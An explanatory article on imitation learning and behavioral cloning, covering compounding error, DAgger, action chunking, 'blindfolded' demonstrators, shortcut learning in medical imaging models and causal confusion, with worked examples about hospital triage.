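Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players. Suppose that in some position 40% of players see how to trap the opponent's queen, while the rest make a dozen different mistakes, none chosen by more than 10%. At a temperature of 1, the copy goes wrong 60% of the time, just as the players do. Near 0, it traps the queen every time. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and they blunder at different moments, so the vote can avoid most of these blunders even though no single player does so for a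 whole game.

The researchers' measurements fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average in games played by the version trained on players rated up to 1000. Much of this increase came from a few positions where the gain was larger, sometimes more than five points.

Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the third network did no better than its players. In their view, a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. They found less variety in the 1500 group's moves, but they could measure it only in positions that came up often, which left out most of the middle of the game. Goldberg quotes a similar warning about linear models from Cronbach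 and Gleser, that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of their decisions will reproduce it.

Zhang and colleagues caution that their networks removed errors, which is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise, or that a low temperature produces new abstract reasoning. Their theory also assumes that conditions are the same in use as in training, so it doesn't apply to a hospital facing a new disease.

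*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) extends this work by distinguishing three ways for an imitator to outperform its sources:

- Skill denoising removes errors, as in the chess networks, provided that the experts' errors are unrelated.
- Skill selection combines specialists. If one nurse is best with children and another with chest pain, and each mostly sees those patients, a model can learn from the better nurse in each case.
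- Skill generalization puts together pieces of knowledge from different experts to handle something that none of them could handle alone. This requires varied data that includes examples of knowledge being combined.

Selection and generalization do more than remove experts' mistakes, and they may matter a great deal for language models, which learn from the writing of a huge number of specialists. But the evidence comes from controlled experiments, and the framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Training on outcomes can take a model beyond anything in the recorded expert behavior, but the extra performance then doesn't come from imitation.

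### What the vote throws away

A majority vote discards well-founded minority decisions along with careless ones. In the earlier example of ten patients with identical records, nurses put the three with grey faces at level 2 and the other seven at level 3. At a temperature of 1, a behavioral clone would assign the two levels at random in the same proportions and agree with the nurses 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). At a temperature near 0, it would put everybody at level 3 and agree 70% of the time. It would agree more often because it had stopped assigning level 2, which would also reduce each grey-faced patient's chance of getting the right level from 30% to zero.

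If the nurses also make many ordinary mistakes, the copy can make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients are having a stroke that affects their speech but not their vital signs. The nurses recognize nine of these strokes but misjudge 99 of the other 990 patients because they are tired or interrupted, so they make 100 mistakes in total. Fatigue doesn't affect the copy, and it misjudges only 50 of the 990. But it has no information about speech, so it misses all ten strokes and makes 60 mistakes in total.

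These numbers are invented but plausible, since the South Korean triage model also had no information about speech. The copy makes 40% fewer mistakes than the nurses but has lost their ability to recognize this kind of stroke. The loss would barely affect C, because C is a correlation over all patients and only one in a hundred is affected. Whether the hospital should prefer the copy depends on how much worse it is to miss a stroke than to make someone with a sprained ankle wait too long.

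## Why do copies fail in situations the record does not cover?

A copy can make fewer mistakes than the expert on familiar cases and still fail badly on unfamiliar ones. Engineers saw both effects in the first experiments with behavioral cloning, around 1990. Researchers later worked out how a copy's own mistakes can lead it into situations the expert never faced, and found several ways to prevent this.

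### Skills that people could show but not describe

Behavioral cloning began as a way around the bottleneck that had held back expert systems. The British computer scientist Donald Michie and his colleagues asked skilled people for demonstrations instead of rules. According to Sammut's *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (1996), they first used the method in 1990, to balance a pole on a moving cart.

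Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* describes a later experiment with the same task. Eight students practiced on a simulation slowed to an eighth of normal speed. They had to push the cart left or right until it stood in the middle of its track, without letting the pole fall. The screen showed only four bars, and nobody told the students what the bars stood for. Bratko then asked two students who had succeeded at least once to write their method as a program. They spent about a week on it, and none of their programs completed the task, although control theory offers a one-line formula for it.

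One of the two, who by then knew what the bars meant, later gave a learning program ten seconds from each of two of his runs. The program produced several controllers that worked. Bratko compared one of these controllers with the student. The controller matched his performance but used a different method, changing the direction of the push about five times as often.

Bratko got closer to the student's style by describing the runs in terms a person could perceive, such as whether the pole was leaning left or right, and by including the previous push. The resulting controller also worked well with new starting positions and changes to the equipment, though this was not due to imitation alone, because Bratko had tuned parts of it by hand.

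### Autopilots copied from pilots

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) had three people each fly the same plan 30 times in a flight simulator. The plan was to take off, climb to 2,000 feet, make two turns, line up with the runway and land. The simulator logged about 90,000 events, each pairing a control action with the aircraft's state shortly before it, to allow for the pilot's reaction time.

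The researchers built a separate copy of each pilot because the three flew differently. They divided the flight into seven stages and had a program learn four decision trees for each stage, one per control. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an action. One tree for take-off amounted to pulling back hard on the stick if the plane was moving and its nose was no more than 4 degrees up, and otherwise holding the stick level. Because of the built-in delay, the nose usually ended up at about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot achieved.

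The copies flew very smoothly. Pilots' logs contain slips and the corrections pilots make after their attention has wandered, but the learning program removed much of both by pruning branches that rested on few or inconsistent examples. Michie's group had already noticed the same improvement in pole balancing and called it the clean-up effect. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they imitated for the same reason.

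Camacho and Brazdil (2001) note that the controllers from this experiment and a similar one in 1994 lacked robustness and were highly complex. Sammut reports the same problems in controllers copied from people operating a simulated container crane. Some outperformed their trainers but couldn't handle much variation in the starting conditions or disturbances along the way.

The clean-up effect may have contributed to the brittleness. A pilot who corrects a lapse shows how to get back on course, but pruning treats such corrections as noise because they are rare. The log contains few of them partly because, in calm air, a good pilot who has reached the right height and heading has nothing more to do. In 1994, a student named Arentz added random turbulence to the simulator, so the pilots had to keep correcting. Copies trained on these flights coped with varying conditions.

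Sammut also reviews work by Kerr and Kibira, who logged how a skilled scheduler moved workers between stations in a simulated telephone factory. The log contained many disruptions, because the scheduler moved workers partly in response to breakdowns, absences and parts piling up. In 25 simulated shifts with random variations, a copy built from the log did at least as well as the scheduler. Behavioral cloning can therefore reproduce a good deal of adaptation when the record shows the expert adapting.

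### Actions without goals

Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, attributed the failures to the way the flight copies linked situations directly to actions, with no information about what the actions were for. A pilot who is too low knows that the plane must climb and that either more throttle or a higher nose will achieve this, so if one control fails, the pilot can use the other. A copy that has only learned to pull the stick in that situation has no basis for choosing another action, and outside its training data it "can fail entirely".

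Their remedy was to learn goals and the effects of actions separately. A system called GRAIL worked roughly as follows:

1. From the pilot's log, it learned rules about goals, such as the nose angle to aim for at each height. One such set of rules called for a steep climb until about 1,900 feet and a shallower one near 2,000.
2. From the same log, it learned rules about effects, such as how fast the nose rises for a given position of the elevators (the flaps on the tail that tilt the plane up or down).
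3. In flight, it compared the current angle with the goal and picked the action whose effect would best close the gap.

GRAIL's rules for take-off filled 65 lines of code instead of 221, and those for landing filled 680 instead of 8,542. However, GRAIL could only approach the runway reasonably well, while the older copies could land. Bain and Sammut expected GRAIL to be more robust but had not yet confirmed this.

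An earlier system called CHURPS had achieved more robust flight, and its design allowed for control failures. But it depended on experts to estimate how strongly each control affected each goal, and to specify the goals much more precisely. For the left turn, for example, the pilots had been told only where to begin and which heading to reach, while CHURPS also needed target ranges for roll, pitch, airspeed and climb speed. Needing this input from experts brought back some of the interviewing that behavioral cloning was supposed to avoid.

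Inverse reinforcement learning, a later relative of goal-based cloning, also tries to infer the goal behind the expert's actions. A copy with the right goal can in principle find a new way to reach it. But it still needs to predict what its actions will do, and if it learned their effects only from ordinary flights, those predictions may be wrong in a damaged plane.

### How small mistakes add up

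A copy can get into unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes, as well as through outside events like turbulence or a failed control. If a copy of an expert driver steers slightly too far left, it sees a view of the road that the expert rarely saw. It is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes it further from the expert's path.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how large this compounding error can become. Suppose a task has T steps, and the copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations like those the expert faced.

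1. The probability that the copy has made at least one mistake by step t is at most tε.
2. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the copy somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong too.
3. The expected number of bad steps is then at most ε × (1 + 2 + … + T), which equals εT(T + 1)/2.

The total error can therefore grow with the square of the task's length, on the order of εT². In ordinary prediction, where one mistake doesn't affect the next case, it would be only εT.

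With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, a copy that never recovers spends about 37 steps off course on average:

100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) ≈ 37

A copy that recovers immediately spends about one. The effect of length is easier to see with a smaller error rate:

| Error rate per step | Steps | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
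| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

Doubling the length roughly quadruples the damage if the copy can't recover, but only doubles it if the copy can. A test on held-out examples from the expert's own runs would not show this difference, since both copies in the first row would score 99%.

The triage model fails when the new disease arrives because the world has changed, leaving the model off-distribution. Compounding error is not the cause, since the level the model gives one patient has little influence on who arrives next, and each decision is therefore close to a single-step task. Compounding error matters more when a model steers a car, adjusts one patient's treatment over several days or writes a long text, where each new word depends on the words it has already written.

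### Asking the expert about the copy's mistakes

If a copy fails because the expert never visited the situations it gets into, engineers can ask the expert about those situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a copy on the expert's own runs.
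2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the record, train a new copy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

Researchers tested the training method DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so karts can fall off. The copy set its steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. When the researchers trained it only on a human player's laps, adding more laps didn't reduce its falls. The laps were much alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the copy almost never fell after five rounds, and never after fifteen.

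In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that could calculate the exact result of each move. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Copies trained on its games often got stuck against obstacles because the record contained no example of getting unstuck. More games from the expert didn't help, but DAgger did, because the copy got stuck during training and the expert could supply the right move.

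The strength of the mathematical guarantee depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let ε now be the copy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let u be the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The copy's extra loss is then at most uTε. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and this bound grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. The guarantee for DAgger also assumes that a single model of the chosen type can fit the expert's answers in all the situations collected, and it requires more rounds of training for longer tasks.

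DAgger is demanding in practice because an expert has to be available throughout and the copy has to act while it is still poor, which is harmless in a game but could harm patients on a hospital ward. It also finds only the situations that the copy's mistakes lead to, so it would not have shown the hospital's model a disease that had yet to reach the city. All the knowledge about how to recover still comes from the expert's individual answers.

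### When longer tasks carry no penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that under certain conditions the length of the task doesn't matter for behavioral cloning. For more than a decade, many researchers had taken the εT² result to mean that plain behavioral cloning was unsuited to long tasks.

In a simple case, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose that a possible copy would depart from the expert at some point in 5% of runs. The probability that it would match the expert throughout 100 recorded runs is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, whether each run has 50 steps or 500. Training is therefore very likely to reject this copy in favor of one that fits the record better. With enough recorded runs, the copy that training selects will match the expert from beginning to end in nearly every new run.

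The proof needs several assumptions:

- Training minimizes the logarithmic loss, which is the formula given earlier for behavioral cloning.
- The models that training can choose from include one that acts exactly as the expert does.
- One model makes the decisions at every step, instead of a separate model for each step.
- The total payoff of a run has a fixed limit, however long the run is. If every step adds its own payoff, the copy's shortfall grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than T².

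If the expert sometimes chooses at random between actions, the shortfall can again grow with T², unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that DAgger requires.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot, with runs of 50 to 500 steps, and on an Atari game. As predicted, the copies did not fall further behind the expert in longer runs. Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert interactively, as DAgger does, can't in general improve on copying from a fixed record without further assumptions about the models. They accept that querying probably helps in practice, and say that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

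The second assumption is the most likely to fail when the expert is human, since no model can act exactly like a nurse who responds to a patient's grey face if the record omits it. The racing game may have had a similar problem, because its copies steered by a weighted sum of pixel colors, which was probably too simple to reproduce a human driver's steering. The theory also assumes that new runs take place under the same conditions as the recorded ones, so it explains how a copy can stay on the expert's path, but not how it can adapt when new conditions require a different path.

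### When steering errors grow

The argument about matching an expert exactly applies to choices from a list, such as chess moves or triage levels, but not to a continuous value such as a steering angle, where a copy will nearly always be slightly off. The outcome then depends on whether the system damps or amplifies these errors.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that the errors can grow exponentially, which is much faster than T². An error that grew by 10% at each step would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result, which covers two cases. In both, the expert can recover from small disturbances, and the expert's behavior and the physical system change smoothly.

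In the first case, the system is stable on its own, meaning that the effects of a small push die away without correction. The copy's errors can still grow exponentially if the copy is a smooth function of the current situation alone, because its slightly wrong reactions can destabilize the system. In the second case, the system may be unstable without the expert's constant corrections, and no training method that uses only the expert's ordinary runs can rule out exponential growth.

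The theorems describe worst cases, so they show that some tasks behave like this but not that most do. The walking robot used by Foster and colleagues also had continuous controls.

Zhang and colleagues proved that action chunking solves the problem for stable systems. The copy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries out all of it before observing the situation again. Robot engineers already did this, mostly for other reasons. It works here because the copy's small errors have time to fade before it reacts to them. The copy must carry out the sequence, not only predict it, and the sequence must be long enough, though a fairly short one usually suffices. Under these conditions, the copy's total error is at most a fixed multiple of its error on the expert's runs, however long the task is. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller keeps the arm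 close to whatever position the copy specifies.

For systems that may be unstable, engineers have to change how they record the expert. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but record the action the expert intended. The noise keeps knocking the expert slightly off course, the expert keeps correcting, and the copy learns the corrections. Some runs must remain free of noise, since a copy trained only on disturbed runs learns a slightly shifted path. The proof assumes smooth behavior and an expert who can recover from small disturbances. Unlike in DAgger, engineers collect the data only once and don't have to return to the expert after each round. On one simulated running robot, the method did about as well as more elaborate ones that keep consulting the expert.

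This is close to what Arentz did with turbulence in 1994, but there is now a theory of why it works. Action chunking, by contrast, makes a copy more reliable by making it briefly less responsive, so a robot that benefits from it has not become better at adapting. If someone moved the target halfway through a sequence, the robot would carry on toward the old position.

### Demonstrators who cannot see the answer

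Noise and turbulence make experts show how they recover. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from the experts, so they also had to show how they find things out. The copies learned from the full record, with nothing hidden.

One test used a computer game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Ordinary demonstrators saw the whole maze and took a short route to the cheese. "Blindfolded" demonstrators saw only the area around the mouse and had to explore, so they averaged about 52 steps instead of 29. Both groups supplied 20 successful runs through each of 200 mazes. Copies of the two groups did about equally well on those mazes. As training went on, the copy of the blindfolded demonstrators kept improving on new mazes, while the copy of the ordinary demonstrators got slightly worse on them.

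The blindfolded players had also produced more data, since their runs were longer. To check whether this mattered, the researchers gave the copy of the ordinary players more than twice as many runs, enough to match the total number of steps. It still did poorly on new mazes.

In another test, people remotely controlled a robot arm to push a peg into a hole of the same shape. Software masked the hole in the video shown to the blindfolded demonstrators, who had to try different positions and angles until the peg went in. The copies learned from demonstrations with a square peg and a star-shaped one, and then faced two shapes that were new to them:

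| What hid the hole from the demonstrators | Square (trained) | Star (trained) | Plus sign (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate visual noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy visual noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Mask over the hole | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The success rates are based on 24 attempts per shape, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 20% and 100% is far too large to be luck. Under heavy noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, so their copies had poor examples to learn from. The right amount of hiding has to be found for each task.

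Zisselman and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem. Part of the copy's expected shortfall on new tasks grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of tasks demonstrated and I measures how much the demonstrator's behavior draws on information about the particular task. Halving I reduces this part as much as doubling the number of tasks would. The theorem also counts any loss from the demonstrator doing worse when blindfolded. It assumes a fixed list of actions, a demonstrator who doesn't act at random, and a set of models that includes one that acts exactly like the demonstrator. The robot's movements in the peg experiment were continuous, so the theorem strictly applies only to the maze experiment.

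The likely explanation is that someone who can see the hole demonstrates where this particular peg goes, while someone who can't see it demonstrates how to find out, a method that also works for an ellipse. The copy needs memory to learn this method, because what to try next depends on what has already failed. The researchers used networks that keep track of earlier steps.

The most efficient performance may be the least informative demonstration, because an expert who already has the answer has no reason to search, check or correct. The planning program that never touched an obstacle played excellently, but its play was poor material to learn from. Hatano and Inagaki make a similar point about human learning in their comparison of the farmer and the greenhouse gardener.

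The tests did not show that the robot had learned everything the demonstrators knew about pegs. Both new shapes required the same kind of search as the old ones, and nobody tested the robot with a blocked hole or a broken peg. A demonstrator would presumably notice after a while that the search was hopeless and stop. The researchers kept only successful runs of the maze game, so its record contained no example of anybody giving up.

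Nurses who are unsure about a patient ask another question, repeat a measurement or come back in ten minutes, and these steps would be as useful with a new disease as with a familiar one. If a hospital logged these steps in order, and not just the final triage level, a model trained by behavioral cloning could learn when nurses recheck patients, including some whose first readings seemed fine.

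## Does the model use the expert's reasons?

A copy can agree with an expert on familiar cases while relying on a cue the expert would have ignored. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it occurs with the right answer in the record but is not a reason for that answer. The image model that recognized horses by a watermark had learned a shortcut.

Testing a model on held-out cases from the same source can't show whether it uses the expert's reasons. If a watermark appears on every horse picture in a collection and on no others, the same is true of the pictures set aside for testing. A model that detects horses and one that detects the watermark then get the same score, however large the test is. Their answers differ only on pictures that have a horse or the watermark but not both.

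### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels came from radiologists' written reports, so the networks were in effect copying radiologists' readings.

One network learned to detect pneumonia from X-rays taken at Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Given two new X-rays from this combined pool, one with pneumonia and one without, it gave the one with pneumonia the higher score 93.1% of the time. That fell to 80.5% when both X-rays came from Mount Sinai and 73.3% when both came from the NIH. It was 81.5% for X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data.

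The combined test was easier because knowing a patient's hospital helped predict the label. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as pneumonia but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so most pairs consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, scored 86.1%. Networks can also learn to tell which hospital an X-ray comes from. A separate network trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough by themselves.

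To see whether networks exploit such differences, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pairs ranked correctly, same two hospitals | Pairs ranked correctly, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
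| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new X-rays from the same hospitals. They did no better on X-rays from Indiana, though those figures are rough because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Many early COVID-19 models were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The researchers trained models the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources then separated the two groups perfectly.

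Their networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose or fell depending on which marker the image received. The odds changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. Some labels in this study came from laboratory tests rather than experts, but a network copying radiologists could have learned the same shortcut.

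### What has improved

Developers can now avoid some of these problems by choosing better data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one popular COVID-19 dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

Researchers have also become better at detecting shortcuts, mainly by changing one thing in an image and checking whether the answer changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to real chest X-rays. The edits changed the predictions of every existing model tested, even for other diseases. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since the generator often also enlarged the heart. Training a model on the edited images reduced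 the problem and improved its accuracy for five of six diseases at other hospitals. But each edited image had only one added disease, and the new model tended to underestimate the probability of a disease when another was present.

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight openly available systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then swapped each X-ray for one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. Even the four systems that clearly used the image changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers. A language model given only the question got 55.3% right, a higher score than two of the systems that received the X-ray. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions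 where the right answer was always yes, because it nearly always answered yes.

The leading commercial models are at least better at handling missing or blank images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that leading systems often guessed correctly on medical benchmarks even without the images. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, by giving them a blank image with a question about a lesion. None reported a lesion, and all asked for a better image. The instructions offered that option, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

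Gurram and colleagues then erased the lesions from 219 medical images and filled in the gaps. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The nine models were right on 83% to 89% of the images that still contained a lesion, but they also reported a lesion on 41% to 62% of the erased images. The models may have been responding to the surrounding tissue, to traces of the edit or to remains of the lesion. Two specialists checked 36 of the erased images and still saw the lesion in 16. On the other 20, which the specialists accepted as clear, the models reported a lesion 43% of the time.

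The researchers also trained a small model on edited images. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and was about as accurate as the commercial models when the lesion was present. However, on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, it was no better than the starting model at telling frames with a polyp from frames without one. A later version, also trained on unedited frames, improved on such pairs, including those from a new hospital.

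Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't necessarily teach it to use the expert's reasons, because a shortcut that produces the right answer earns the same reward as a good reason. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with a version that other developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers about medical images. With the image, the further-trained version was 58.8% accurate, not significantly better than the original's 56.5%. Without the image, it was 54.8% accurate, compared with 34.5% for the original.

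Zafar and colleagues added a reward for the model changing its answer when they replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. This raised accuracy to 63.3%, but the model also became more likely to keep its answer when they scrambled the image, so it is unclear how much more it relied on what the image showed.

### Why a brake light can look like a reason to brake

In imitation learning, the expert's actions can create shortcuts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from a camera behind the driver. The picture includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but the model can treat it as a cause, a mistake called causal confusion.

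Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes for three seconds in every thirty. The brake light comes on one picture after the driver presses the brake and goes off one picture after the driver releases it. A model that brakes only when the light is on then matches the driver in 298 of every 300 pictures, or 99.3%. When the model drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light stays off until the model presses the brake.

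If engineers cover the dashboard, the model has to predict braking from something else, such as pedestrians. Giving a model more input can therefore make it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues showed this in the Atari game *Pong* by printing the player's previous move as a number in a corner of the screen. The model that could see this number predicted the expert's moves on held-out examples better than a model that couldn't, but it scored lower when it played.

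They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. Copies given the car's past positions predicted the expert's held-out decisions better than copies without them, but drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions. Compounding error makes this worse, because a copy that relies on its own previous action tends to repeat its mistakes.

The problem persists in current robots. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning", though they note that some researchers explain such failures differently. In their system, a large model proposes each movement and a small network learns from a human operator how to correct it. They prove that if the small network receives the proposed movement as input, its task is equivalent to learning the operator's entire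 movement from scratch, and more data can't change this, so they withheld that input. With two hours of human data, the system's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

Engineers can't always solve the problem by removing inputs, since a car's recent path also contains useful information. They need to find out which inputs the expert responds to. The record may not show this, but an experiment can. If the driver doesn't brake on an empty road when the light is on, but does brake for a pedestrian when the light is off, the light isn't why the driver brakes.

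de Haan and colleagues turned this into a method:

1. Train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs. With 30 inputs, there are about a billion subsets, and each is a hypothesis about what the expert responds to.
2. Find situations in which these hypotheses lead to different actions, and ask the expert what to do there. Alternatively, let the network act on different hypotheses and record its score.
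3. Use the results to estimate how much each input helps, and keep the inputs that do.

In two simple control tasks, letting the network act identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also helped, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which collects an expert's answers in situations the network reaches. In the Atari games, letting the network act worked but asking the expert didn't. The network that succeeded there used the game score to learn which actions turned out well, in addition to imitating the expert.

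In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting conditions instead of relying on a score or further answers from the expert. Under certain assumptions, their method never discards an input that influences the expert, but they demonstrated it only on two simple control systems.

### When the expert saw something the record lacks

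These methods can only choose among inputs the model receives. If the hypothetical hospital's record doesn't include skin color, the model can't learn to respond to a patient's grey face. It may use something that often goes with a grey face, such as arriving by ambulance, but this will stop working if the ambulance service changes which patients it carries.

Hidden information causes another problem in tasks with several steps. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from a record of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

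If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly predict a prize, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. When the model has to choose for itself, it can only pick a box at random. But if it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it will again be certain of a prize. The correct probability is one half:

P(prize | the expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize | the model opens box 1) = ½

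The error can persist even when the results contradict it. Ortega and colleagues also describe a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, choosing each of the others 10% of the time. The copy starts with a probability of 20% for each machine being the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing:

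- If it learns only from the result, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls to about 8%.
- If it also treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%.

The copy is then more likely to play machine 3 again, even though that machine just failed to pay. In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, copies that made this mistake mostly played a wrong machine. Copies that learned only from the results settled on the best machine in all three runs.

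Similarly, suppose hospital nurses give oxygen to patients whose lips look blue, but nobody records the color. A model copying them might give oxygen to a few similar patients more or less at random. If it then treated the oxygen as a sign that a nurse had seen something alarming, it might order more intensive treatment.

Ortega and colleagues summarize the difficulty by saying that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". Their solution is to let the copy act during training while an expert who has the hidden information says what the right action would have been. DAgger uses a similar procedure to deal with unfamiliar situations, but here the expert is needed even if the record contains every possible sequence of events. Learning to adapt in this way from a fixed record requires some assumption about what the expert knew, and the researchers considered it an open problem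 in 2021.

The problem is small when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Engineers can also avoid it by hiding from the expert whatever the model can't observe, as in the experiment where demonstrators couldn't see the hole for the peg.

A language model that only imitates text could make the same mistake by guessing a fact and then treating the guess as if an informed writer had stated it. Reinforcement learning can counteract this because it trains a model on the results of its own outputs, so current chatbots may not behave like the copy at the slot machines.

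### Experts use shortcuts too

Criticizing a model for using cues such as the hospital of origin may seem unfair, because doctors also rightly consider how common a disease is where they work. Experts can also rely on cues unrelated to the illness. And a cue that experts don't recognize may be valid. If a model had been the first to find the signs of infection that neonatal nurses used, doctors might have dismissed them.

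Whether a cue still predicts the right answer in a new setting is a better criterion than whether experts approve of it. The nurses' signs passed a test of this kind when researchers confirmed them at another hospital, but the left-right markers failed. The same criterion applies to experts, and it would count against a doctor who moved from Mount Sinai to Indiana and still expected Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia.

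Testing a network at another hospital doesn't always reveal that it relies on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts work in many hospitals. For example, a network can recognize a patient's sex from an X-ray almost anywhere, and can use it to predict the disease wherever more men than women are affected.

Zech and colleagues discuss a shortcut that is even harder to detect. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A model that relies on the tube may do well at every hospital that tests it on patients already under treatment, but it could miss the condition in people who have just arrived at the emergency department. The test has to include patients with a collapsed lung and no tube to show whether the model can detect the collapse itself.

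The criterion also depends on the range of settings. Normal vital signs stop being a good reason to let a patient with a mild cough wait once the new disease arrives. The nurses' reason had limits that nobody had needed to know before then, but that doesn't mean they had been using a shortcut.

A model might also find a new sign of a collapsed lung that works in untreated patients at every hospital. Doctors would have good grounds to use it, even though the model hadn't learned the radiologists' reasons. But they would be less able to predict when it might stop working, because they wouldn't know why it worked.

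## Does accurate prediction force a model to learn underlying causes?

A model that relies on a shortcut will eventually make a wrong prediction if the cases are varied enough. One might therefore expect a model that predicts experts' decisions very accurately, over a wide range of cases, to have learned what makes those decisions right. Some AI researchers hold a similar view of language models, while others think no amount of predictive success could show that a model has learned this.

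### The culprit's name

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses the example of a detective novel to argue that accurate prediction forces a model to learn underlying causes. On the last page, the detective gathers everybody and names the criminal. To predict that name, a model has to work out from the plot what each character intended and was capable of. In the talk excerpted in *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?*, Sutskever says that as these predictions improve, "the understanding of the text keeps on increasing".

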